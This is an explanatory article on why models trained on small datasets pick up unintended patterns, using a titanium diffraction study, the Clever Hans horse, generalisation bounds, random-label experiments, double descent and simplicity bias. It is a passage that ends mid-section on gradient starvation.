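# Learning from small datasets and the unintended patterns that models find

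## What it means to learn from few examples, and what an unintended pattern is

Machine learning gets a rule from examples when nobody can write the rule down. The people who build a model start with a mathematical function that has many adjustable numbers. They give it inputs together with the right answers and run a training procedure that changes the numbers until the function's outputs come close to those answers. Because the procedure adjusts the numbers only to improve this match, the model can use any regularity that goes with the right answers, whether or not the designers had it in mind. When there are few examples, a great many regularities fit them. Small datasets are common wherever one example requires a biopsy, a slot at a particle accelerator or an hour of a specialist's time, so much of the evidence on the problem comes from medicine and the experimental sciences.

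### Two networks and 250 diffraction patterns

Redad Mehdi and colleagues at Case Western Reserve University published an unusually clear example in *Communications Materials* on 19 October 2026. Radar Digital's *AI uses noise to analyze X-rays accurately, study indicates* (2026) describes the work. The material is Ti–6Al–4V, a titanium alloy with roughly 6% aluminium and 4% vanadium, used for aircraft parts and medical implants. Its atoms pack in two crystal structures, or phases, called α and β, whose proportions affect how the metal behaves under load. The task was to estimate those proportions from an X-ray image.

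The physics behind the task has long been well understood. According to Bragg's law, planes of atoms a distance $d$ apart reflect X-rays of wavelength $\lambda$ strongly only when the beam meets them at an angle $\theta$ for which $n\lambda = 2d\sin\theta$, with $n$ a whole number. The resulting bright spots are called Bragg reflections, or Bragg peaks. Because α and β have different spacings, each phase produces its own set of rings on the detector, and a physicist can compare the brightness of the two sets to work out how much of each phase the metal holds. The recording, called a diffractogram, also contains much that has little to do with the rings, such as X-rays scattered by the air or the apparatus, uneven response across the detector, and random noise in single pixels.

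Mehdi and colleagues compared two neural networks, which are models built from layers of simple connected units. One, called IE, was first trained on ImageNet, a large public collection of labelled photographs. The other, ISE, had a further stage of training on simulated diffractograms, which a program computes from physics for any mixture of phases the researcher chooses. The team then trained both on the same 250 experimental diffractograms, a small number even for this alloy. *Phase Identification in Synchrotron X-ray Diffraction Patterns of Ti–6Al–4V*, an earlier project, trained its networks on 3,008 experimental patterns and tested them on 1,100 from another set.

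Both networks had similarly high accuracy in conventional tests. They differed in robustness tests, which generally alter an input in ways that should not change the answer, and in their attention maps. An attention map is a form of attribution map, a picture that scores how much each part of the input contributed to the output. IE relied on background texture and pixel noise, while ISE relied mainly on the Bragg reflections.

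The comparison is informative because the two networks differ so little. Both were trained on the photographs and the same 250 measurements, so ISE's additional training on simulated patterns is the natural explanation for its use of the peaks. However, the comparison covers only two networks and one alloy. Because training is partly random, it doesn't show how often repeating the IE route would again produce a network that relies on the background.

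It is not unusual for a network to encode the background of an image. *Explainable machine learning for diffraction patterns* examined a network that sorts crystallography images into hits, which are worth analysing, and misses. The network encoded both the Bragg peaks and the background, and focused on the regions with peaks when there were any. Its performance also varied with the number of visible peaks. Encoding the background does harm only if the network's answer depends on it, which is plausibly more likely when the intended signal is faint.

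### The basic terms

The 250 diffractograms are a training set, the examples used to set a model's adjustable numbers. Each has a label, the right answer, which here is the share of each phase. A feature is any property of the input that a model could compute and use, such as the brightness of one ring or the graininess of a patch between rings. The intended cue is the feature that the designers want the model to base its answer on, here the Bragg reflections. A held-out test set is a group of examples that researchers keep out of training and later use to measure error.

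Some notation makes the relations between these exact. Let $S$ be the training set and $P$ the source that produced it: this alloy, this detector, these settings. For a rule $h$, write $R_S(h)$ for its average error on the training examples and $R_P(h)$ for its expected error on new examples from the same source, which a held-out test set estimates. The generalisation gap is the difference between them,

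$$R_P(h) - R_S(h).$$

A model that has only stored its training examples has $R_S(h) = 0$ and a large gap. IE's good results in conventional tests suggest that its gap was small.

A different detector, a longer exposure or another laboratory's furnace would change the source of the data. A difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on is called a distribution shift. We write $Q$ for the new source and $R_Q(h)$ for the error of $h$ on data from it. A small generalisation gap does not limit $R_Q(h)$, because nothing in $S$ or in a held-out sample from $P$ comes from $Q$. A network can therefore be accurate on every image its developers have and still be useless on images from another laboratory.

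Pretraining is training first on a large general dataset, and fine-tuning is further training on a small one for the task at hand. Mehdi and colleagues gave IE and ISE different pretraining and the same fine-tuning. Both "read the peaks" and "read the background" fitted the 250 examples well enough, so something other than those examples must have determined which rule each network learned. A learning method's inductive bias is whatever leads it to one rule rather than another when both fit the training data. The network's architecture and training procedure contribute to it, and the diffraction study is evidence that pretraining does too. The two networks also illustrate underspecification, in which many models score equally well on held-out data yet behave differently in use.

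### Noise, coincidence, confounders and leaks

When people hear that a model "learned noise," they may think of any of four faults, and more data of the same kind fixes only two of them.

A model overfits when it learns details of its training examples that do not recur in new examples from the same source. For example, a network might identify one training image by a speck of dust and memorise its label, which does not help it classify other images. More data usually fixes this, because a rule that holds across thousands of images lowers the error on all of them, while memorising the speck lowers it on only one.

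A chance coincidence involves a feature that also appears in new data but matches the label only because the sample is small. In ten photographs of dogs and ten of cats, nine of the dogs may happen to face left. In new photographs, the animals that face left will be cats as often as dogs. The match weakens as more photographs are added, at a rate that depends on how many features could have produced a coincidence.

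A confounder is a factor that influences both the input and the label, and so links them in every sample collected the same way. For example, if one of several hospitals receives the sickest patients and puts its own metal marker in the corner of its X-ray images, the marker predicts disease. Ten thousand more images from the same hospitals would only make the link look more certain, because the link is real in data from those hospitals. Different data, such as images of healthy people from the hospital that uses the marker, would weaken the link.

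In the physical sciences, the laboratory can be the confounder instead of the hospital. Scientists at SLAC National Accelerator Laboratory, with two researchers from Penn State University, had four laboratories test the same catalyst for turning carbon dioxide into carbon monoxide. Penn State's *Variations between labs can misinform scientific AI models, team reports* (2026) explains that experimental protocol and standardisation of equipment governed how much the results varied. The laboratory therefore affects the measurement, and it would become a confounder if the laboratories also tested different things. If one worked mainly on promising catalysts and another mainly on poor ones, a model trained on their pooled records could predict success from each laboratory's effect on the measurements rather than from the chemistry.

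Leakage is information in training or testing that would not be available when the model is used. A model trained to predict pneumonia from hospital records may rely on antibiotics that a doctor prescribed after the diagnosis. More records of the same kind would not help either, because they contain the same information. A confounder such as the hospital's marker is still present in a new image, though its link to the disease may have changed, whereas the prescription does not yet exist when the model has to make its prediction.

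Training data can also leak into the test set. The earlier project on Ti–6Al–4V used videos of diffraction patterns recorded during heat treatment, in which neighbouring frames are nearly identical. Splitting such frames at random would put near copies of the training images into the test set, and a network that had only memorised its examples would appear to generalise. Testing on a separate recording, as that project did, guards against this.

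The diffraction case probably involved a confounder or a leak rather than overfitting, even though the network was using "pixel noise". Truly random noise cannot help with an image the network has never seen, and IE did well in conventional tests. Unless that was luck on a small test set, the background must have carried some information about the phases.

Temperature could be the confounder, if the 250 patterns came from heated samples as the earlier ones did. Heating turns α into β and also strengthens the diffuse scattering between the rings, so the background would be stronger in the patterns labeled β. This is a guess, and near-duplicate images could have produced the same scores. Dividing the data differently would address near-duplicates, but a temperature effect would require different data.

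### Clever Hans and the definition of a shortcut

Researchers often call this sort of success a Clever Hans effect, after a horse in Berlin in the early 1900s that appeared to do arithmetic, tapping out answers with a hoof. The psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed in 1907 that the horse was responding to small involuntary movements people made when the taps reached the right number. Hans failed if the questioner did not know the answer or stood out of its sight.

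Hans's audiences had seen many correct answers and would have learned nothing from seeing more. Pfungst made progress because he changed the conditions. A questioner who believed that seven and five make eleven would provide an even sharper test, because the questioner's posture would then indicate eleven taps when the correct answer was twelve. An example like this, in which the shortcut and the intended cue point to different labels, is a counterexample.

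Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020), in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, the survey from which much of the field takes its vocabulary, define a shortcut as a decision rule that does well on standard benchmarks but does not carry over to harder conditions. In the notation above, with $\varepsilon$ for the largest error anyone would accept, a rule $h$ is a shortcut when

$$R_S(h) \le \varepsilon, \qquad R_P(h) \le \varepsilon, \qquad R_Q(h) > \varepsilon,$$

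while the intended rule keeps its error at or below $\varepsilon$ on all three. An overfitted rule already fails at the middle inequality. By extension, a shortcut is also the feature on which such a rule rests: one that predicts the label in the collected data, is not the intended cue, and stops predicting the label when conditions change.

Testing on a held-out sample from $P$, however large, cannot distinguish a shortcut from the intended rule, because both satisfy the two inequalities that can be checked on such a sample. Under the definition, whether a rule is a shortcut also depends on $Q$. If a steelworks always used one detector at one setting, a rule that relied on the background might never fail there, and whether to call it a shortcut would depend on which changes of conditions one thought worth guarding against. There is no neutral way to choose $Q$, so the designers have to say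 where they expect the model to work.

An unintended feature is not always a shortcut. If a network predicts the label from something no expert had thought of, and the prediction remains accurate in other laboratories, on other instruments and in other populations, then the third inequality never becomes true and the network has found a regularity that people had missed. At first, researchers cannot distinguish such a feature from a shortcut, because both are unintended and both produce good scores.

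### How small is small

Whether a dataset is small depends on the number of candidate features, each of which could match the labels by chance, and on the variety of conditions under which the model will have to work. The area detectors that record diffraction patterns typically have more than a million pixels, and a network can combine those pixels into far more features than that. 250 labels rule out very little when there are so many candidates.

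At the other extreme, a model can lose most of its training data and remain almost as accurate. A Polish news report, Chip.pl's *Zabrali modelom AI aż 99% danych. Nie uwierzysz, co stało się później* (2026), describes an experiment on networks that predict electron density, meaning how electrons spread through the space around atoms. The researchers took four systems (aluminium, water and two alloys), each with between 38.6 and 51.1 million training points from quantum-mechanical simulations, and deleted points to see when the networks began to fail. Accuracy was practically unchanged after they deleted 90% of the data. Errors rose when they deleted 99%, but if the remaining points were well chosen, the networks still gave energies accurate enough for most purposes in computational chemistry.

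The researchers attribute this result to redundancy in the data. Each point had 236 to 295 features, but these were so correlated that the researchers estimated the data had only about 65 to 90 independent dimensions. Electron density at a place also depends mostly on the nearest atoms, and the same local arrangements recur, so most of the millions of points were repeats. Keeping only the hardest points gave worse results than keeping a representative range from easy to hard.

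One per cent of those datasets is still roughly 390,000 to 510,000 points, more than most laboratories have. The networks mostly did very well on new atomic configurations, but their error in the energy exceeded the accepted threshold for the alloy CrFeCoNi with two atoms missing from its structure. Hundreds of thousands of examples were enough for the networks to learn the arrangements that recurred often, but they were too few, or too similar to one another, for the networks to learn this one.

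## Why a small sample is compatible with many rules

### Counting coincidences

Suppose a researcher records 10,000 yes/no features of every example, and none of them has anything to do with the label. Each feature behaves like a coin toss. The chance that a particular one agrees with the labels of all $n$ examples is $2^{-n}$, and the chance that it disagrees with all of them is the same. Complete disagreement is just as useful to a model, which only has to reverse the answer. The expected number of features that seem to predict the label perfectly is therefore

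$$10{,}000 \times 2 \times 2^{-n}.$$

With ten examples, five labelled yes and five no, we would expect about 20 features to match the labels perfectly by chance, but with twenty examples the expected number falls to about 0.02. However, people rarely require a perfect match, and a feature that makes two errors in twenty looks like a very good predictor. Allowing up to two errors multiplies the expected number by 211, because there is one way to make no errors, 20 ways to make one and 190 ways to make two. This raises it to about 4.

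| Examples | Features expected to match every label | Features expected to make at most 10% errors |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 20 | 215 |
| 20 | 0.02 | 4 |
| 30 | 0.00002 | 0.08 |

Each additional example halves the number of perfect matches, so a fixed list of candidates shrinks quickly. In practice the list is rarely fixed. A detector with a million pixels gives a model a million features if it only uses whether each pixel is brighter than usual, and about 500 billion if it compares pixels in pairs. The expected number of perfect matches falls below one after 21 examples for single pixels and after 40 for pairs. Weaker matches remain for longer as examples are added. With 250 examples, the size of the diffraction dataset, roughly 20 of the 10,000 coin-toss features would still agree or disagree with at least 60% of the labels, and a model can add several of them together.

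A confounder's link to the label persists as the sample grows, unlike a chance match. Suppose the metal marker that one hospital puts on its X-ray images agrees with the label in 90% of all images from the hospitals that supplied the data. In twenty images, the marker will agree with the label about 18 times, but about four of 10,000 coin-toss features will do as well by luck. In 2,000 images, the marker will still agree about 90% of the time, while the luckiest coin-toss feature will agree about 54% of the time.

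### A bound that covers every rule at once

The same kind of counting gives a general guarantee. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a book on deep learning theory, proves it using Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound.

Start with a single rule $h$ that someone wrote down before looking at the data. On each training example it is either right or wrong, so its measured error $R_S(h)$ is an average of $n$ independent zeros and ones, with the true error $R_P(h)$ as its expected value. Hoeffding's inequality limits the chance that the two differ by more than $t$:

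$$\Pr\big(|R_S(h) - R_P(h)| > t\big) \le 2e^{-2nt^2}.$$

This isn't enough for machine learning, because training looks at the data first and then settles on a rule whose measured error is low. The lucky rules are exactly the ones it will find. The way around this is to ask for more: that measured and true error be close for every rule on the list, so that it no longer matters which one training picks. The union bound states that the chance of at least one of several events is at most the sum of their separate chances. For a list of $H$ rules,

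$$\Pr\big(\text{some rule is off by more than } t\big) \le 2He^{-2nt^2}.$$

Now set the right-hand side equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solve for $t$. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every rule on the list satisfies

$$|R_S(h) - R_P(h)| \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln H + \ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

For $H = 10{,}000$ and $\delta = 0.05$, the margin is about 0.25 at $n = 100$ and 0.025 at $n = 10{,}000$. A rule that gets 10% of 100 training examples wrong could therefore have a true error of 35%. The margin depends on the number of rules only through its logarithm, so squaring that number, to 100 million, widens the margin at $n = 100$ only from 0.25 to 0.33. Narrowing the margin tenfold takes a hundred times as much data.

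The bound is somewhat loose. It requires 26 examples to be 95% sure that no coin-toss feature fits perfectly, but by direct count 19 are enough. A sharper version holds for rules that make no training errors. A rule with true error above $t$ gets all $n$ examples right with probability at most $(1-t)^n \le e^{-nt}$, so the same union argument gives $R_P(h) \le (\ln H + \ln(1/\delta))/n$, or about 0.12 at $n = 100$.

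This reasoning rests on three assumptions. The list of rules has to be fixed before anyone sees the data, though the choice from the list may come afterwards. The examples have to be independent, which rules out using neighbouring frames of one video as separate examples. Most importantly, the training data and the later data have to come from the same source. In *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, a review of this theory for philosophers, Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026) call this a substantial assumption about the uniformity of nature. The bound relates $R_S$ to $R_P$ but does not include $R_Q$, the error under changed conditions.

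### Screening variables, and the one-in-ten rule

People often unknowingly break the requirement that the list come first. In 1983 the statistician David Freedman described fitting a linear regression, which predicts an outcome as a weighted sum of variables, to pure noise. With 100 observations and 50 variables unrelated to the outcome, the share of the outcome's variation that the equation appears to explain, $R^2$, comes out near the ratio of variables to observations, here one half. At the usual 5% significance level, two or three of the 50 variables pass an individual test, and at a lenient 25% level about twelve do.

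At this stage, a test of the whole equation gives an unremarkable result, as it should. But if the analyst drops the weak variables and refits the equation to the same data, it now has few variables and a good fit, and the test can be highly significant even though every variable is noise. This is Freedman's paradox. The test would be correct if somebody had chosen the twelve variables in advance. Because the analyst used the data to choose them, $H$ should include every set of variables that the analyst would have been willing to keep.

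To limit this sort of overfitting, medical researchers use the one-in-ten rule, a rule of thumb that allows one predictor for every ten events, meaning cases in the smaller outcome group. If 20 of 200 patients die, a model of who dies may use two predictors, both specified beforehand. Stricter versions require 20 events per predictor, or 50 when an automatic procedure adds and drops variables.

The rule has not held up well as a general standard. Vittinghoff and McCulloch argued in 2007 that five to nine events per predictor can be enough, depending on the question. Van Smeden and colleagues found in 2016 that the ratio is not a reliable guide to the minimum sample size in logistic regression, the usual method for yes/no outcomes. They suggest calculating the expected prediction error from the number of predictors, the total sample size and the proportion of patients with the event, then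 collecting enough patients to reduce that error to an acceptable level. The rule makes little sense for images. It would require ten million events for an image of a million pixels, even though neighbouring pixels are so alike that the image has far fewer separate features than pixels.

### More features than examples

When a linear model has at least as many independent features as examples, a perfect fit is certain. Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, set out the argument. Put the $d$ features of each of the $n$ examples into one row of a table $X$, and the labels into a column $y$. Fitting the training data exactly means finding weights $w$ with

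$$Xw = y,$$

which is $n$ equations in $d$ unknowns. If no row is a weighted sum of the others, which requires $d \ge n$, these equations have a solution for every possible $y$. The labels could be correct, shuffled or invented.

If $d$ is greater than $n$, there are also infinitely many solutions. Suppose there are three features and two examples, $(1,0,1)$ with label 1 and $(0,1,1)$ with label 0. The weights $(1-t,\,-t,\,t)$ fit both exactly for any number $t$, but their prediction for a new example $(0,0,1)$ is $t$, which can be anything. The third feature always appears together with another one in the training examples, so the data do not determine its weight. In general, adding to $w$ any $v$ with $Xv = 0$ leaves the predictions on the training set unchanged but can change them on other inputs. With 250 diffractograms of a million pixels each, there are at least 999,750 linearly independent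 choices of $v$.

Neural networks are at least as flexible as linear models. Zhang and colleagues proved that a two-layer network with only $2n + d$ weights can reproduce any labels on $n$ inputs of $d$ numbers each. CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, has 50,000 training pictures. At the image size they used, the formula gives about 102,000 weights, while one of the ordinary networks they trained had 1.65 million.

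### Networks that fit random labels

Zhang and colleagues tested whether normal training could find such arbitrary solutions by replacing every CIFAR-10 training label with a random one and training the same networks with the same settings. A small version of Inception, an image network developed at Google, reached 100% accuracy on the random labels. It scored 9.78% on the test images, about what guessing would give. When trained on the true labels, it also reached 100% on the training images, but it scored 85.75% on the test images. Training on random labels took only modestly longer. On ImageNet, with 1.28 million photographs in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network fitted 95.20% of the random labels.

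"Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization" tested the effect of regularisation, which means measures that discourage a model from fitting every detail, such as a penalty on large weights. With a weight penalty and randomly cropped training images, a network's test accuracy on the true CIFAR-10 labels rose from 85.75% to 89.05%. The network generalised quite well without these measures, so regularisation can't be the main reason it generalised.

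The finite-class bound cannot explain the good result on the true labels. If a computer stores each of the 1.65 million weights in 32 bits, the network can express $2^{32 \times 1.65\text{ million}}$ rules. The margin for 50,000 examples is then about 19, although the error cannot exceed 1. Researchers call such a bound vacuous. Sterkenburg and colleagues point out that the random-label results count against the idea that training reaches only a small part of this list of rules. If the reachable rules were few and simple, training would have failed on random labels. Any bound that covers all the rules the network can reach, for all possible labels, has to allow for a gap of 90 percentage points, because the network produced one.

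Correct labels don't guarantee generalisation. In *Escaping Parameter Space*, Göring, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained six-layer networks on photographs of house numbers and added a penalty that pushed apart the networks' internal representations of images with the same label. Training accuracy stayed near 100% while test accuracy fell towards the 10% expected from random guessing. Good and useless rules could therefore fit the same labelled photographs almost equally well.

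### Benign overfitting and double descent

A network that fits every training label also fits the wrong ones, but this often does little harm to its predictions, contrary to what statisticians used to expect. This is called benign overfitting, though Sterkenburg and colleagues prefer "benign interpolation" because "overfitting" already implies that the predictions got worse. Zhang and colleagues gave an early example using MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. They fitted its training labels exactly with a kernel method, which is a linear model in a very large set of features. The test error was 1.2%, and regularisation did not reduce it.

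Linear models show how a model can fit a wrong label and still predict well. Suppose the real pattern lies in a few strong features, and each example also has thousands of weak features that differ almost at random from one example to the next. If one label is wrong, the model can fit it by putting tiny weights on the weak features of that example. A new example has a different mixture of weak features, so the effects of these weights mostly cancel out and its prediction hardly changes. This works only if the weak features greatly outnumber the training examples. Otherwise, fitting the noise makes predictions on new examples worse, as textbooks describe.

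Noise also limits how small a bound on the generalisation gap can be. If even the best possible rule errs on a fraction $q$ of cases, a model with no training errors has a gap of at least $q$. Sterkenburg and colleagues conclude that no amount of data can bring a bound on the gap below $q$ for such a model. So the classical theorems, in which the bound shrinks towards zero, are still true but don't apply here, because their conditions aren't met.

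A related pattern, called double descent, can appear as models grow. Belkin and colleagues named it in 2019 after measuring test error in increasingly flexible models. The error first fell, then rose as the models became just flexible enough to fit the training set exactly, and then fell again, sometimes below its earlier minimum. In a linear model, the peak comes where the number of features $d$ equals the number of training examples $n$. Exactly one set of weights then fits the data, and it has to reproduce the noise in every label, which may require very large weights. With more features, many sets of weights fit, and ordinary training tends to find one with small weights. This tendency is part of the method's inductive bias, which counting the available rules does not capture.

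Because of the peak, adding examples to a small dataset can increase test error. A model with 250 features and 200 training examples is past the peak, and adding 50 more examples moves it back onto the peak. Nakkiran showed this effect in linear regression in 2019, although a suitable penalty on large weights largely prevents it.

Researchers disagree about how fundamental double descent is. Curth and colleagues argued in 2023 that for several of the simpler methods, the second descent disappears and the old U-shaped curve returns when flexibility is measured by the effective number of parameters. They did not cover deep networks, but Göring and colleagues did, widening ResNet-18, a standard image network, up to 32 times and splitting its error bound into parts. The network's internal representation of the images improved steadily as it grew. The peak came only from the final layer, which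 made poor use of an already adequate representation near the threshold.

### Bounds from compression and PAC-Bayes

Theorists have tried to recover useful guarantees by not treating all rules alike. Before seeing the data, give each rule $h$ a weight $\pi(h)$, with the weights adding up to at most 1, and let the allowed failure probability for that rule be $\pi(h)\,\delta$ rather than an equal share. The union bound works as before. For error rates, the result, which Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues (2025), in *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale*, use as their starting point, is

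$$R_P(h) - R_S(h) \le \sqrt{\frac{\ln(1/\pi(h)) + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

A natural choice is to favour rules with short descriptions. If a trained network can be compressed into a file of $L$ bits, set $\pi(h) = 2^{-L}$, and about $0.69L$ replaces $\ln H$. The number of rules the network could have expressed no longer matters. A file of 1,000 bits gives a margin of 0.08 with 50,000 examples, but with 250 examples the margin is 1.2, which is vacuous. Guaranteeing a gap of at most 0.1 from 250 examples at 95% confidence requires a description shorter than three bits, which is enough to single out one rule from a list of seven.

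PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") apply the idea to a random choice among rules. Training produces a distribution $Q$ over networks, for instance by adding noise to the trained weights, and the bound concerns the average error of a network drawn from $Q$:

$$\mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q} R_P(h) \le \mathbb{E}_{h \sim Q} R_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi) + \ln(2\sqrt{n}/\delta)}{2n}}.$$

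The term $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,\pi)$, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far training has moved $Q$ from $\pi$, the distribution fixed before training. If a network stays accurate when considerable noise is added to its weights, $Q$ can be broad and this term can be small.

These bounds used to be vacuous for most networks of practical size, but they have improved a good deal. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026) certified a ResNet-18 with a test error of 5.84% on CIFAR-10. They trained a simpler substitute that has a good bound, measured how often the two networks disagreed on unlabelled images, and added that rate to the substitute's bound. This guaranteed an error of at most 35% with a compressed substitute and 28% with a PAC-Bayes substitute, whereas an older bound based on the size of the weights gave a figure with 21 zeros.

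Their tightest result, 17%, used a substitute trained on a random part of the data and checked on the rest, which is close to an ordinary held-out test. Even for the compressed substitute, most of the accuracy came from earlier training on half the data, and the compressed part, about 0.03 kilobytes, added little if anything. Göring and colleagues acknowledge that their method also derives from held-out testing. They remove a fifth of the training images at a time, use the removed images to check whether nearby points in the network's internal representation share a label, and add terms for disagreement and instability. This gives an error bound of 12.4% on CIFAR-10 for a network with a test error of 4.3%, and a bound of 44.6% against a test error of 19.4% on CIFAR-100 (which has 100 classes). So by 2026 the best guarantees were within about a factor of three of the measured error, but they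 needed tens of thousands of images and relied heavily on holding some of them out.

The bounds are still wide for language models, which have far more data. In a worked example for a typical model, Finzi and colleagues get a margin of about 1.8 nats per token (a nat is a unit of information, a token a word or piece of one), compared with a training loss of about 2. The problem is harder with small samples, such as when choosing the best instruction for a language model from a few examples. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows so many 50-token instructions that, with equal weights and 250 examples, the margin exceeds 1. *Prompts Generalize with Low Data* (2025) describes this problem and tightens the bounds with a more informative $\pi$, which helps only if the weights fixed in advance suit the task.

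### Why none of these bounds catches a confounder

The bounds above limit only the generalisation gap, which is small for a rule based on the hospital's marker. The rule is wrong on about 10% of the training images and about 10% of new images from the same hospitals, and with 10,000 images even the simple finite-class bound limits the difference between these error rates to 2.5 percentage points. That bound is correct, but at a hospital that puts the marker on every image, the same rule would classify every patient as sick.

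Generalisation guarantees based on compression, if anything, favour the unintended rule. "Look for a bright patch in the upper corner" is a much shorter description than any rule for recognising diseased lungs, so at equal training error it gets the tighter guarantee. Benign overfitting doesn't solve the problem either, because it explains how a model can fit noise in individual labels without that noise affecting its predictions on new examples, and the bright patch appears in the new examples too.

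Göring and colleagues report guarantees under what they call distribution shift. They took networks pretrained on other images, classified each picture by its nearest neighbours in the network's representation, and calculated guaranteed error rates for ImageNet and for ImageNet-V2, a later collection of photographs for the same classes. For the best network, the guaranteed error was 23.1% on ImageNet and 43.0% on ImageNet-V2. But they calculated the second figure from labelled ImageNet-V2 pictures, and could not have derived it from the ImageNet pictures alone.

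## Which of the fitting rules training selects

### A cue of size 1 and a shortcut of size 5

Two features are enough to show how training settles on one rule when many rules fit. Suppose the intended cue has the value 1 in every example labelled +1 and −1 in every example labelled −1. A shortcut has the values 5 and −5 in the same examples, so every training input is either $(1, 5)$ or $(-1, -5)$. A linear model with weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ fits all the examples exactly if

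$$w_1 + 5w_2 = 1.$$

The weights $(1, 0)$, which use only the intended cue, satisfy this. So do $(0, 1/5)$, which use only the shortcut, and infinitely many other pairs. The pair with the smallest sum of squares is $(1/26,\ 5/26)$, and with these weights the shortcut supplies 25/26 of the output. If the shortcut flips and the input becomes $(1, -5)$, the output is $1/26 - 25/26 = -24/26$, which is wrong.

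Gradient descent, the standard training procedure, finds exactly this pair if the weights start at zero. It changes the weights in small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error fastest. With squared error and $x = (1, 5)$, a step of size $\eta$ is

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(1 - w \cdot x)\,x.$$

Every step is a multiple of $(1, 5)$, so the weights stay on the line from zero in that direction, and only one point on that line fits the data. The shortcut's weight grows five times as fast as the cue's because its input is five times as large. The model then multiplies each weight by its input, so the shortcut's contribution to the output grows 25 times as fast as the cue's.

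The argument also applies to any linear model with more features than examples. Starting from zero, gradient descent can only reach weights that are sums of multiples of the training inputs. Any other solution that fits adds some $v$ that leaves all the training predictions unchanged, so $v$ is at right angles to every training input and adding it makes the weights larger. With the usual classification losses, the weights keep growing for as long as training continues, but Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that their direction converges to the one that separates the classes by the widest margin. In this example, that direction is again $(1, 5)$.

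Which rule training selects depends on the units of measurement. If the shortcut had size 0.5 instead of 5, it would supply a fifth of the output, and flipping its sign would leave the answer correct. Adding one counterexample, the input $(1, -5)$ with the label +1, would also remove the shortcut, because $(1, 0)$ would then be the only solution. A model with thousands of spare features can fit a counterexample while still using the shortcut.

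### Simplicity bias

A neural network can build features that take several steps to compute, but training tends to settle on rules that need fewer steps. Researchers call this simplicity bias, and many have used it to explain why large networks generalise at all. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* that this bias can be extreme.

The inputs were lists of 50 numbers. A single threshold on the first number separated the two classes. Each of the other 49 numbers was also enough for perfect accuracy, but a model needed several thresholds to use it because the classes alternated in five bands. After training, the researchers shuffled some of the numbers between examples to break their link with the label. Shuffling the first number reduced the networks' accuracy to chance. Shuffling all 49 others at once had no effect on the networks'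 answers and hardly any on their raw outputs. The networks were able to learn the bands, since they reached 100% accuracy when the first number was absent from the training data.

An image version gave the same result. Each image had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones always above trucks. Four standard image networks relied entirely on the digit, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

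Shah and colleagues also added noise to the simple number so that it could predict only 95% of labels, while each of the other numbers (now with seven bands) could still predict all of them. The networks used the noisy number anyway and got 94–95% accuracy on new data. Tuning the learning rate and other settings didn't help. So simplicity bias can lower accuracy even on an ordinary held-out test, where a shortcut normally does well.

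These are artificial datasets in which the simple feature predicts the label for almost every example. *Hierarchical Simplicity Bias of Neural Networks* (2023) reports that complex features keep their predictive power when the simple ones predict the label only within certain subgroups. The resulting network resembles a multi-level decision tree, which seems closer to what we would expect from real images.

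Researchers don't agree on what "simple" means. *Sometimes less is more* (Paren, 2026) lists several definitions, including ones based on the number of straight pieces in the decision boundary, the number of parameters a model needs, and how easily one can read the feature from an untrained network. Outside specially constructed cases, a feature that is simple by one definition is probably simple by the others. Paren's experiments use parity, where the label depends on whether a hidden half of the input's bits contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer inputs make the feature harder to learn, and flipping some labels makes it less predictive.

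On these data, transformers (the architecture behind most language models) coped better with noisy labels than multilayer perceptrons (plain stacks of fully connected layers). The transformers had more trouble with complex features, even perfectly predictive ones, whereas the perceptrons kept improving with more data. In one comparison, doubling a transformer's width and training time and giving it 240,000 examples instead of 8,000 lowered its test accuracy. Its training accuracy was low too, so the larger dataset had slowed learning rather than caused overfitting. Paren did not match the two architectures in size, learning rate or regularisation, which may explain some of the difference.

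How much data does it take to move a network from a simple rule to a better one? Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat training as data compression. A rule $p$ costs $L(p)$ bits to describe, and it also costs an average of $D(p)$ extra bits per label to correct its predictions, compared with the best possible predictor. For $N$ examples the total is

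$$L(p) + N\,D(p).$$

With few examples the description dominates, so a simple shortcut is cheapest. The intended rule becomes cheaper once $N$ exceeds

$$\frac{L(\text{intended}) - L(\text{shortcut})}{D(\text{shortcut}) - D(\text{intended})}.$$

Suppose the intended rule is always right but takes 1,000 more bits to describe than a shortcut that is right 90% of the time. Correcting the shortcut's errors takes about 0.47 bits per label, so the intended rule gives the shorter total description only after roughly 2,100 examples. With 250 examples, the corrections take only about 117 bits, far fewer than the 1,000 extra bits the intended rule needs. If the shortcut always agrees with the intended rule on the training data, there are no errors to correct, and adding more examples of the same kind won't favor the intended rule. More varied examples could, if the two rules disagree on some of them.

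Marty and colleagues also predict that models switch a second time at large $N$, to complex cues that identify where an example came from. A smaller dataset can therefore occasionally protect against a shortcut. They tested the theory on handwritten digits with added colours and watermarks, and report that networks moved between features in the order that optimal compression predicts.

### Gradient starvation

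This seems inconsistent with the networks that kept using a 95% predictive feature when 100% predictive features were available. That dataset may have been below the switching point. The training process may also explain the difference, because an ideal compressor compares finished rules, while gradient descent builds one rule gradually, and what it learns first affects what it can learn later.

*On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018) introduced the term gradient starvation for this, after finding that frequent features slow the learning of rarer ones. Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Starvation*, worked out a fuller theory. Classifiers usually train on the cross-entropy loss, which for two classes is $\log(1 + e^{-m})$, where $m$ is the model's output multiplied by the correct label. The example's pull on the weights is proportional to

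$$\frac{1}{1 + e^{m}}.$$

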